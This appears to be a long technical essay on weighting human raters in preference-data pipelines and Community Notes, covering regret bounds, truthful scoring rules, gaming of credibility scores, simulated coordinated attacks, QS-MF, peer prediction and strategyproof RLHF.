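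Hao and Duan prove that over $T$ rounds with $N$ raters, the system's regret, the amount by which its total squared error exceeds that of the best single rater, is at most $3\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. This bound grows more slowly than $T$, so the average regret per round approaches zero. But for five raters and 100 rounds, the bound is 0.27 per round, while a developer who ignored the raters and always predicted 50 percent would have a squared error of at most 0.25 per round. After 10,000 rounds the bound is 0.027 per round, but reaching that point would take 192 years at the weekly pace Hao and Duan give as an example. The bound covers the worst case, so the rule may do much better.

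They also prove that equal weights can leave regret that never shrinks, using a case in which one rater is always exactly right and the rest are badly wrong. In a panel of five, the other four reports would have to miss the outcome by an average of at least 0.88, so the result has little bearing on panels of reasonably good raters.

The truthfulness claim depends on scoring raters by squared error. If a rater believes the probability is $b$ and reports $r$, the expected squared error is $(r-b)^2 + b(1-b)$, which is smallest when $r = b$, so an honest report gives the highest expected weight. The argument comes from *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017), which studied forecasters seeking credibility and found that truthful rules are easy to design when the loss is quadratic.

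Both guarantees depend on an outcome that the raters can't influence. If the developer used the panel's own weighted labels instead, the self-confirming loop would return. The rule also requires customers to judge the same pairs as the raters. A developer with reliable customer judgements could train on them directly, so the raters are mainly useful for giving an answer sooner.

Hao and Duan also assume that raters care only about their weight in later rounds. A rater who wants to steer the model might exaggerate. If she holds one fifth of the weight and reports 100 percent when she believes 60 percent, she shifts the current average by 8 percentage points and expects to lose only about 2 percent of her later weight.

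Even a rater who wants only influence may care about her share of the total weight rather than her raw weight, since doubling everyone's weight gives nobody more influence. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues make this point in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020), and show that a rule of the same form as Hao and Duan's is no longer truthful when raters care about their share. In their example, one expert believes 50 percent and all the others report zero. With five experts and a step size of 0.12, that expert's best report is about 52 percent. The gain from such misreports may usually be small. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) cites a result for a related algorithm in which the profitable distortion shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

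Freeman and colleagues restore truthfulness by subtracting the panel's weighted average error from each rater's error before updating the weights, but they prove truthfulness only for raters who look one round ahead. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) uses a different rule to extend exact truthfulness to raters who plan further ahead.

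Hao and Duan tested their rule with prompts from a dataset of Reddit posts, but they generated the raters' preferences and the customers' choices at random. In the simulations, the weights sorted raters by accuracy. These results provide no evidence about how people would respond to the rule.

### Newcomers and re-registration

In Hao and Duan's model, the same raters take part in every round. If people could join later, a starting weight of 1 would give them too much influence, because every weight falls with time. After 100 rounds, the better rater in the example has a weight of 0.30, so a newcomer who has not yet judged anything would count 3.3 times as much as she does.

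A bad rater can exploit this by opening a new account. If the rater's old account has a weight of 0.048 and the new one starts at 1, the switch multiplies their weight by 21 and gives them 69 percent of the total, while the better rater's share falls from 61 to 21 percent. If the developer keeps the same step size, the better rater needs 66 rounds to overtake the new account, and by then the bad rater could have opened another.

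The developer can start newcomers lower:

| Starting weight after 100 rounds | Compared with the better rater | Gain for a bad rater who re-registers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 times | 21-fold |
| Average of current weights, 0.098 | 0.33 times | 2-fold |
| Lowest current weight, 0.048 | 0.16 times | None |

Starting newcomers at the lowest weight removes the reward for re-registering, but it protects whoever joined first. A newcomer with the same error as the better rater loses weight at the same rate, so the ratio between their weights stays at six to one. Even a newcomer who made no errors would need about 150 rounds to catch up. The better rater could also become as bad as the rest of the original panel and keep her lead over them indefinitely.

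These figures follow from the formula, and nobody has observed them in a real panel. Community Notes has a related weakness. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) explain in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the algorithm places new raters near zero on the viewpoint scale until they have rated enough notes. Because the algorithm estimates the helpfulness of a note that viewpoint can't explain, raters who appear neutral affect that estimate most. A partisan with a new account can therefore briefly count as a neutral rater.

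The programme's entry rules make this harder to repeat. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors need a verified phone number, an account at least six months old and no recent violations of the platform's rules. Such requirements make new identities harder to obtain but don't lower an honest newcomer's weight.

### How concentrated influence is

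Nudo and colleagues analysed about 184 million Community Notes ratings by 1.3 million people from January 2021 to December 2025. About 20 percent of raters cast 80 percent of the ratings. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 when one person does everything, was 0.78. The researchers describe activity as increasingly concentrated in a shrinking core, but the yearly coefficient has stayed close to 0.8 since rising from 0.69 in 2021 to 0.78 in 2022.

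Ratings are similarly concentrated in newer data, from June 2026. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.718, with the top 1 percent of raters casting 23.1 percent of ratings, an average of about 4,600 each, and the top 10 percent casting 61.5 percent. The lower coefficient isn't evidence that concentration fell, because Andreou and Sirivianos excluded people with fewer than ten ratings.

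Nudo and colleagues measured the effect on outcomes by rerunning X's published algorithm without the most active raters. When they removed ten people, 4,587 of 152,565 notes, or 3 percent, lost Helpful status, and 7,768 notes that had been Not Helpful changed status. The most active tenth of raters were also more politically polarised than the rest, judging by which party's posts they defended or criticised through their ratings.

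The experiment shows that the outcome for some notes depends on very few people. The researchers don't report what would happen if they removed the same number of ratings at random, so part of the effect may come from losing so many ratings. They also let the algorithm rescore old notes, whereas X locks a note's status after two weeks.

This concentration arises because some people choose to rate more than others. Community Notes counts everyone above its helpfulness threshold equally, so the figures aren't evidence that credibility scores entrench raters.

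The closest figure for language models also measures the amount of work. In Anthropic's 2022 project, roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80 percent of the data. The researchers evaluated only this prolific group when they chose workers for the quality of their conversations, so high output improved a worker's chance of further work.

Goyal and colleagues propose a version of Community Notes that would weight raters directly by their agreement. Their method estimates how closely each rater's ratings match the notes' estimated quality, after allowing for viewpoint. Raters who match it more closely get more influence on those quality estimates. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, the method needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings to match the existing method's accuracy on heavily rated notes.

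The real data has no independent measure of quality, so accuracy there means closeness to an estimate built from many ratings. If that estimate is wrong, a method could reach it sooner and reinforce the mistake. In synthetic data with known quality, the method separated good raters from bad ones and reduced errors, which is better evidence that the loop can help.

The method's scores could still penalise raters for a lasting difference in outlook. Andreou and Sirivianos found that raters also disagree along a second dimension, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. If an algorithm models only one dimension, raters with an unusual position on the other may look insensitive to quality and lose weight. Goyal and colleagues report that their gains persist when they model two dimensions, but this result doesn't show which raters lose influence.

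### Remedies and their costs

Capping weights is the most direct protection against a single dominant rater. In the panel of four, capping her weight at 1.2 lets the other three outvote her when they all agree. The cap lowers the labels' accuracy from 90 to 86 percent if she is 90 percent accurate, but raises it from 60 to 65 percent if she is only 60 percent accurate. It helps whenever her true accuracy is below 77 percent. Nudo and colleagues suggest capping individual activity on Community Notes or giving hyperactive raters less weight, but they haven't tested either. A limit on activity might leave many notes with too few ratings.

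Decay makes old results count for less. A developer could add it to Hao and Duan's rule by multiplying the logarithm of every weight by 0.95 before each update. Raters with errors of 0.10 and 0.25 would then settle at weights of 0.79 and 0.54. A newcomer starting at 1 would count only 1.3 times as much as the more accurate rater, but the more accurate rater's advantage over the others would shrink from six to one to about 1.4 to one. With a multiplier of 0.99, the weights would settle at 0.30 and 0.048, preserving both that advantage and the reward for re-registering. An equally accurate newcomer who started with a low weight would at least catch up eventually, with the gap in log-weights halving every 69 rounds.

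Scores can also entrench raters by determining who gets work. If a developer sends most comparisons to high scorers, a good rater with an unlucky start has little chance to recover. Assigning some work at random adds to every rater's record. If five raters share 100 randomly assigned comparisons a week, each gets about 20, as many as on a short entry test.

Freeman and colleagues include random selection in a truthful rule for developers who consult one rater per round. The bound on its total regret grows with $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ for a standard rule that isn't truthful. With 100 times as many rounds, the bound on average regret falls by a factor of 4.6 under the truthful rule and 10 under the standard one. Komiyama and colleagues also get the $T^{2/3}$ rate in a similar setting, and attribute it to keeping separate rounds for exploration.

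Random assignment also makes scores easier to compare. A rater who knows exactly how customers split has an expected squared error of 0.24 on comparisons that split 60 to 40, but only 0.09 on those that split 90 to 10. If one rater received only the closer comparisons and an equally good colleague received only the clearer ones, Hao and Duan's rule would give the colleague about six times as much weight after 100 rounds.

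Probation keeps a newcomer's votes out of the labels until the developer has scored enough of them. This removes the immediate benefit of re-registering, but scoring the votes against existing labels can favor newcomers who share the dominant rater's mistakes. Suppose the dominant rater's accuracy has fallen to 0.6 and she still decides every label. A newcomer who is right 90 percent of the time would agree with those labels only 58 percent of the time, and would fail a threshold of 0.66 like the one on Community Notes. Someone who made the same mistakes as the dominant rater would pass. Known-answer questions avoid this problem, as long as the incumbents didn't supply the answers.

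Separate scores for each subject stop a rater's reputation in politics from deciding labels in chemistry. However, each subject then has fewer raters, which makes it easier for one of them to dominate. To decide every label alone, a rater needs an estimated accuracy above 77 percent when there are three other raters at 60 percent, but only 69 percent when there are two.

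## Gaming the scores and scoring rules meant to resist it

A rater can raise their credibility score without judging any better. Raters are more tempted to do this the more the score affects their pay, access to work or influence over the finished model.

### How raters can game a score

Checking a rater's licence doesn't tell a developer who does the rating. The document may be forged, or the licence holder may open the account and rent it to someone else. Questions with known answers can reveal that someone else has taken over, if the developer looks at recent results. Suppose the licence holder gets 38 of the first 40 questions right and the renter then gets 14 of the next 20. The account's lifetime accuracy is still 87 percent, but its accuracy on the last 20 questions is 70 percent.

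Raters may also learn to recognise the test questions. Someone who recognises 80 percent of them, answers those correctly and flips a coin on everything else will score 90 percent on the tests and 50 percent on the real work. Their votes will get a log-odds weight of 2.20, although their accuracy on the real work would justify a weight of zero. Raters who tell each other which questions they have seen can learn to recognise them quickly if the developer has few. If ten raters each see 20 questions drawn at random from a stock of 50, together they will see about 99 percent of the stock, compared with about 18 percent if the stock is 1,000.

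Another shortcut is to paste both responses into a chatbot and submit its choice. Known-answer questions tend to be easy, so a good chatbot will pass them, and it will usually repeat its choice when a comparison comes up again. Raters who use the same chatbot also behave like the copiers described earlier, whose agreement looks like accuracy. A developer can look for pairs of raters who agree too often on comparisons that divide people. If opinion splits 60 to 40, two independent raters agree about 52 times in 100, so 90 agreements would be a strong warning. But two people who both like short answers would agree that often when the responses differ mainly in length, so the developer should use comparisons that divide people for different reasons.

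One person can run several accounts. Six accounts, each with an estimated accuracy of 0.6, can together outvote a rater at 0.9, and the accounts gain credibility by agreeing with one another.

A patient rater can build a good record on easy items, then use the resulting weight to influence a few that matter. If she judges 980 comparisons honestly, with 95 percent accuracy, and deliberately answers 20 others wrongly, her overall accuracy is still 93 percent. Her log-odds weight falls only from 2.94 to 2.60, and the 20 false answers may all concern one politician or one company.

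On Community Notes, a rater who would match the outcome on 80 of 100 notes by voting honestly can similarly cast 14 false votes and still reach the helpfulness threshold of 0.66. In practice, raters can cast more, because false votes that keep a good note from reaching a final status don't lower the raters' scores.

These calculations show what each tactic could do to a score, and they say nothing about how often raters use it.

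### Simulated attacks on Community Notes

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested how many dishonest raters X's algorithm can withstand. They ran the code X published in June 2025 on more than 15,000 simulated datasets. In the standard version, 10,750 raters give about 1.84 million ratings to 20,000 notes, and the ratings are spread across raters and notes as unevenly as in the real data. The researchers set each note's true helpfulness and slant, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes.

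A note is truly helpful in these simulations if its true $i_n$ is above 0.40 and its true viewpoint $g_n$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The suppression rate is the share of truly helpful notes that the algorithm fails to publish, and the pollution rate is the share of published notes that are not truly helpful.

Bad raters rate notes honestly when the notes don't deserve publication. When a note does deserve it, they swap their probabilities of rating it helpful and not helpful. Uncoordinated bad raters do this to every helpful note, while coordinated ones do it only to helpful notes that lean to one side. The researchers tested coordinated groups from zero to at least 25 percent of all raters.

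| Bad raters | Share of all raters | Helpful notes suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 30–40% |
| Uncoordinated | about 12% | 100% |
| Coordinated, honest raters unpolarised | about 20% | 100% of targeted notes, others unaffected |
| Coordinated, conditions most favourable to them | 5% | 90% of targeted notes |
| Coordinated, conditions least favourable to them | 19% | 90% of targeted notes |

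The last two rows combine different levels of polarisation with different tendencies among raters to rate notes from their own side or the other side. Attackers needed the largest share of raters when honest raters were unpolarised and chose notes without regard to side. In the unpolarised case, a fifth of the raters, acting together, cut the publication rate of targeted notes from about 20 percent to about 1 percent.

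Such a small minority can block a note because a note needs almost everyone's approval. In the simplified example from earlier, where $\mu$ is 0.5 and every rater's leniency is zero, a note that everybody calls helpful has an $i_n$ of 0.5. If a share $x$ of the raters call it unhelpful and the algorithm doesn't attribute their votes to viewpoint, $i_n$ falls to $0.5 - x$. Any hostile share above 10 percent then takes the note below 0.40. The high threshold keeps most unhelpful notes off the site, but it also gives a determined minority nearly a veto.

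The helpfulness filter, which drops raters who match too few outcomes, gave little protection. It removed nearly all bad raters while they were rare. Once uncoordinated bad raters passed about 12 percent, they had shifted so many outcomes that their votes matched the consensus and the filter no longer removed them. With coordinated groups, most of the raters it removed were honest. Truong and colleagues blame the filter's breakdown for the algorithm's vulnerability, but the error rates hardly changed when they switched the filter off. The aggregation itself therefore seems weak against these attacks, and the credibility score did little to offset that weakness in these simulations.

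The high suppression rate among honest raters should be interpreted with caution. The researchers put it at 30 to 40 percent in one passage and above 40 percent under all conditions in another. Part of it may come from how the simulated raters behave. By the paper's formula, a typical rater switches from Not Helpful to Helpful when a neutral note's true $i_n$ passes about 0.08, far below the 0.40 needed for publication. Such a rater would rate notes at 0.3 and at 0.5 Helpful more than 99 percent of the time. Only unusually strict raters, about one in eight, would treat the two notes differently, so the algorithm has little evidence to tell them apart. The researchers chose their settings to reproduce the real proportions of the three ratings, but acknowledge that other settings would too.

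Sparse ratings also contribute to the suppression of helpful notes. In a preliminary test in which 2,000 raters each judged all 2,000 notes, the algorithm suppressed only 1.3 percent of the helpful ones.

The real dataset from X had 1.15 million raters, so a fifth of them would be about 230,000 people. But the most active 1 percent cast 23 percent of the ratings, so a much smaller group could supply a similar share. A group could also concentrate on a few posts, a tactic the simulations don't cover. On the other hand, real bad raters would sometimes misjudge which notes are truly helpful, which the simulated ones never do.

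Truong and colleagues describe two parts of the live system, the matrix factorization and the two-thirds filter. Their raters are already in the programme, so the description leaves out X's entry rules, which require a verified phone number and a six-month-old account. The ratings also have no tags for harassment or abuse, which X needs to apply its heaviest penalty. The entry rules would do little to stop real users who agree to vote together.

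The researchers suggest watching for a sudden fall in the number of published notes on one side. To do this, X would need a way to decide which side a note is on without using the algorithm's estimates of $g_n$, which become less accurate during an attack.

### Weighting raters by how predictable they are

After reporting signs of conformity on Community Notes, Alimohammadi and colleagues proposed weighting raters by the stability of their ratings instead of their agreement with the outcome. Their method first fits the usual model and computes each rating's residual, $r_{un} - \hat r_{un}$, the part the model fails to predict. It then averages each rater's squared residuals to get a variance $\hat\sigma_u^2$, and refits the model with that rater's squared errors multiplied by $1/\hat\sigma_u^2$. A rater whose typical residual is 0.2 gets a weight of 25, and one whose typical residual is 0.4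 gets 6.25.

A rater who consistently rejects notes from the majority side, or who is always strict, can keep a high weight because the model learns to predict those ratings. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that if raters report honestly and their remaining errors are independent and average zero, these weights give the most precise estimates of $i_n$ as the data grow.

They tested the method by predicting each week's ratings from earlier ones between July 2023 and June 2024. On average, the median absolute error was 28.0 percent lower than with the ordinary model, but the mean absolute error was only 5.7 percent lower. Typical predictions therefore improved a good deal, while the large errors that dominate the mean shrank much less, if at all. One would expect this from a method that concentrates on fitting people who are already easy to predict.

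Goyal and colleagues argue that inverse-variance weights favour the wrong raters. A rater who approves every note from one side and rejects every note from the other, or who calls every note helpful, is highly predictable but reveals nothing about quality. Goyal and colleagues tested their own version of these weights, which also adjusts for how predictable each note is, and found that weights rose sharply with the strength of a rater's partisanship.

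### QS-MF

Their alternative is Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization (QS-MF), published in April 2026. It adds one number per rater to the Community Notes model:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + h_u + \rho_u\,i_n + f_u\,g_n$$

The new number $\rho_u$, unrelated to the $\rho$ in the earlier model of strategic rating, describes how strongly the rater's votes respond to a note's quality. It can't be negative, and in the ordinary model it is 1 for everyone.

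To estimate it, the program first subtracts what it attributes to leniency and viewpoint, leaving $d_{un} = r_{un} - \mu - h_u - f_u g_n$. It then checks whether these remainders rise and fall with the estimated quality of the notes:

$$\rho_u = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_n i_n\,d_{un} + \lambda}{\sum_n i_n^2 + \lambda}\right)$$

The constant $\lambda$ pulls $\rho_u$ towards 1 for raters with short records. It is about 2.2 with the paper's settings and data. The program then re-estimates each note's quality, giving more influence to raters with a higher $\rho_u$, and repeats the cycle.

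A small example shows how far the two methods can differ. Let $\mu$ be 0.5. Half the notes are good, with an $i_n$ of 0.2, and half are bad, with an $i_n$ of −0.2. Each half contains equal numbers of notes from the two sides, with $g_n$ at 1 or −1. If the notes' values stay fixed, five kinds of rater would get these weights after 100 notes:

| Rater | Typical residual in the ordinary model | Inverse-variance weight | $\rho_u$ in QS-MF |
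|---|---|---|---|
| Approves one side, rejects the other | 0.20 | 25 | 0.35 |
| Approves everything | 0.20 | 25 | 0.35 |
| Approves good notes, rejects bad ones | 0.30 | 11 | 1.97 |
| Flips a coin | 0.54 | 3.4 | 0.35 |
| Approves bad notes, rejects good ones | 0.70 | 2.0 | 0 |

The careful rater in the third row has larger residuals than the partisan because the model predicts about 0.7 for a good note, while she can only rate it 0, 0.5 or 1. Inverse-variance weighting therefore gives her less than half the partisan's weight, while QS-MF gives her more than five times the partisan's weight.

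The last row qualifies the claim that steady dissenters keep their influence under inverse-variance weighting. They keep it if their dissent comes from leniency or from their position on the single viewpoint scale, because the model has terms for both. If a rater consistently disagrees with the crowd about quality, the model counts that disagreement as noise and gives the rater less weight than someone flipping a coin.

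QS-MF penalizes that rater more. Goyal and colleagues reply that a specialist who spots a flaw will regain weight once later ratings confirm it, but if they never do, a correct specialist loses weight permanently. The method in effect reintroduces an agreement score after removing the disagreements it attributes to ideology, so a rater who wants influence still has a reason to guess what others will think of a note's quality.

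In the real data, the weights were much closer together than in the example. The rater at the 1st percentile had 0.48 times the ordinary influence, the median rater 1.01 times, and the rater at the 99th percentile 1.45 times.

The trait also seems to be fairly stable. The researchers randomly split each person's ratings in half and estimated sensitivity to quality separately in each half, using a simpler calculation. The two estimates correlated at 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, but only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50.

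The 26 to 40 percent saving in ratings varies with the number of ratings a note has. QS-MF needed 26 percent fewer ratings to match the ordinary model's accuracy with 40 ratings, and 40 percent fewer to match its accuracy with 160 ratings. Accuracy here means how close a model's estimates are to the same model's estimates a few days later, not to an independent measure of quality.

### How QS-MF held up under attack

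In their first attack test, Goyal and colleagues took real ratings and corrupted between 1,000 and 100,000 of the 172,780 most active raters. A third of the corrupted raters became pure partisans, a third voted at random and a third called everything helpful. Their average $\rho_u$ was between about 0.48 and 0.62, compared with 1.00 to 1.12 for honest raters. The method distinguished the two groups well even when corrupted raters outnumbered the honest active ones, but the corrupted raters kept roughly half the normal influence.

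In a second test, closer to what Truong and colleagues simulated, the researchers formed 100 groups of partisans with established records and had each group rate well-regarded notes from the other side as unhelpful. Each group targeted as many notes as it had members. The table shows how far the targeted notes' quality estimates moved, as an average squared distance in standard deviations.

| Raters per group | Ordinary model | QS-MF | Reduction |
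|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.082 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.146 | 0.104 | 29% |
| 40 | 0.235 | 0.144 | 39% |
| 80 | 0.329 | 0.226 | 31% |

Squaring the movement makes QS-MF's protection look larger. Unsquared, the typical movement with 80 raters per group was 0.57 standard deviations in the ordinary model and 0.48 under QS-MF, a reduction of 17 percent. The paper doesn't report how many of these notes would have stopped being shown under a post.

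The weak protection against the smallest groups is to be expected if raters with good records cast only a few false votes. If the careful rater in the example, whose $\rho_u$ is 1.97, starts rejecting good notes, her $\rho_u$ is still 1.70 after ten false votes, so an attacker with ten targets loses very little. It takes about 80 false votes to bring her down to 0.45.

Goyal and colleagues don't claim that their method is strategyproof, meaning that nobody could gain by voting dishonestly. They point out that someone could rate honestly for a long time and then exploit that reputation on a few targets. A coordinated group could also shift the quality estimates, which are the standard for judging every rater. They suggest giving recent behaviour more weight, or starting newcomers near zero instead of 1 so that raters have to earn their influence. The second change would delay decisions on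 new notes.

On synthetic data with known quality, QS-MF reduced the average squared error from 0.324 to 0.204 when half the raters were bad, and from 0.107 to 0.101 when none were. But the researchers generated the data with QS-MF's own formula, setting $\rho_u$ to 1 for good raters and 0 for bad ones, so the test suits the method unusually well. It also didn't include raters who build up a reputation and then misuse it.

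The real data do not show that either method publishes better notes. Inverse-variance weighting predicts future votes more accurately, but those include partisan votes. QS-MF stabilizes after fewer ratings. To find out which method publishes better notes, researchers would need a sample that independent fact-checkers had judged without seeing the votes. Alimohammadi and colleagues also leave open whether their weights would change how people vote. A rater who understood the weights could gain influence by voting along party lines every time.

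### Peer prediction

A developer can pay raters in a way that makes honesty profitable, instead of adjusting their weights afterward. Goyal and colleagues credit Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser with showing in 2005 that this is possible without known answers. Their method, peer prediction, pays a rater according to how well their report predicts what another rater says about the same item.

Paying raters simply for agreeing with each other doesn't work, because it can reward them for misreporting their judgments. Suppose raters compare responses from a new model and an old one. The new model's response is better 80 percent of the time, and each rater independently identifies the better response 70 percent of the time. When a rater thinks the old model's response is better, there is still a 55 percent chance that a colleague will vote for the new model's, because the new model wins so often.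 A rater paid for agreement would therefore do better to vote for the new model's response too.

Peer prediction takes the rater's report as evidence and works out what it implies about the colleague. If the rater reports A, the chance $q$ that the colleague votes for A is 66.1 percent. If the rater reports B, it is 55.3 percent. The developer then pays one dollar minus the squared error of that prediction, which is $1-(1-q)^2$ if the colleague votes for A and $1-q^2$ if the colleague votes for B:

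| Rater's report | Payment if colleague votes for A | Payment if colleague votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 88.5 cents | 56.3 cents |
| B | 80.0 cents | 69.5 cents |

The rater who thinks B is better expects 0.553 × 80.0 + 0.447 × 69.5, or 75.3 cents, for reporting B and 74.1 cents for reporting A. Honesty earns only about one cent more, which may not be enough to make a busy rater look closely. The developer can widen the gap by multiplying the payments. It also has to know how often A wins and how accurate raters are, because the predictions are calculated from those figures.

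A bigger difficulty is that honesty is a rater's best choice only if the colleague is honest too. If everyone always reports A, each rater earns 88.5 cents and would earn only 80.0 by switching to B. Nobody has a reason to change, although the reports contain no information. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium. In the example, it pays more than honest work, which earns an average of 76.7 cents.

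Some later schemes subtract the agreement expected even between votes on unrelated comparisons. For example, the developer pays a dollar when two raters agree on the same comparison and deducts a dollar when their votes on two different comparisons match. Raters who always report A now earn nothing, while honest raters earn about 5 cents on average. But if all the raters choose the longer response, and the new model writes the longer one half the time, their votes match on every shared comparison and on only half of the unrelated pairs, so they each earn 50 cents on average. Raters who all use the same chatbot could get a similar result, so a developer who pays this way still needs some items whose answers come from a source other than the raters.

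Goyal and colleagues compare their update for $\rho_u$ to a peer-prediction score, since both reward a rater for tracking what others' ratings reveal. The update also shares peer prediction's weakness. If most raters judged notes by the same irrelevant feature, QS-MF would treat that feature as quality.

Payments can also encourage honesty from raters who want to pull the combined opinion towards their own. In a scheme proposed by Park and colleagues, each rater states a probability for every candidate answer, and the developer sets charges that make it best for the rater to be truthful. The idea comes from auction theory, where a bidder may have to pay for the loss their bid causes others. The developer would have to charge the people it has asked for help, or at least pay them less when their opinion changes the result.

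### What strategyproof training gives up

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) consider such payments impractical in many settings and ask what a developer can achieve without them. Their raters care about how the final model behaves, unlike Hao and Duan's, who care only about their own future weight. Each rater assigns a number to every quality a response can have, and the developer wants to maximise the raters' average satisfaction.

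One of their examples shows how a rater can gain by lying. Rater 1 cares only about the first of two qualities, and rater 2 only about the second. Response A has 0.5 of each, while response B has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total of 1 against 0.75, and each rater gets 0.5. If rater 1 instead pretends to dislike the second quality as much as she likes the first, the reported total for A falls to 0.5 and B wins, which gives her 0.75 and rater 2 nothing.

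Their main theorem concerns every training method in which no rater can ever gain by lying. With $k$ raters, the worst-case loss in average satisfaction is at least

$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

on a scale where the best possible average is about 1. Put differently, the method can guarantee no more than $1/k$ of the satisfaction that the best model would give. With five raters that is 20 percent, and more data doesn't help.

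The proof treats training as an election and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. When there are more than two options, a voting rule that never rewards lying must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two options fixed in advance. Suppose the developer always follows the same one of five raters. She values response A at 1 and B at 0.99, while the other four value A at 0 and B at 1. The model gives A, which has an average value of 0.2, although B's average is almost 1. Restricting the choice to two fixed options can be just as bad, because both may be worthless to everyone.

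The theorem concerns worst-case satisfaction, so it doesn't predict an 80 percent loss in ordinary training. It also doesn't rule out honest voting on a single comparison, since a majority vote between two responses gives nobody a reason to lie. But a language model chooses among a vast number of possible responses.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the theorem by accepting that raters have a small incentive to lie and assuming that the developer can adjust each quality of the model's responses independently. Their method estimates how much each rater values each quality, allows for uncertainty in those estimates, and takes the median across raters. It then picks the model that does best under the least favourable estimates.

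A median resists exaggeration. If five raters value a quality at 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the median is 0.4 and the mean is 0.46. If the rater who values it at 0.9 claims a value of 5, the mean rises to 1.28 but the median stays at 0.4. Understating her value could only move the median away from what she wants.

Using a median to resist manipulation has a drawback even when every rater is honest, because a median ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose three raters slightly prefer brief answers and value length at −0.1, while two strongly prefer long ones and value it at 1. The mean is 0.34, which favours long answers, but the median is −0.1, which favours brief ones.

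The method's guarantees depend on the number of raters $k$, the comparisons per rater $n$ and the number of qualities $d$. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible responses, they are

$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{loss in satisfaction} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Collecting four times as many comparisons from each rater halves the possible gain from lying. Adding raters shrinks the first part of the loss but enlarges the second. If the panel doubles, each rater must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part steady. MultiPref has 227 raters with about 184 votes each. With only ten qualities, the second part would be about 53, which is too large to be informative when satisfaction is on a scale of about 1. The method may do much better than its bound, but the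 theorems offer reassurance only under conditions far from those of a panel this size.

The assumption that the developer can adjust each quality separately is also doubtful for text. A response can't become much shorter and keep every detail, so a rater who wants brevity might gain by understating how much she values detail.

The method uses no credibility scores, so a rater can't build up a reputation and exploit it later. But it assumes that each account belongs to a different person. If the rater who values the quality at 0.9 opens two more accounts, the median rises from 0.4 to 0.6, even though she reports her true preferences.
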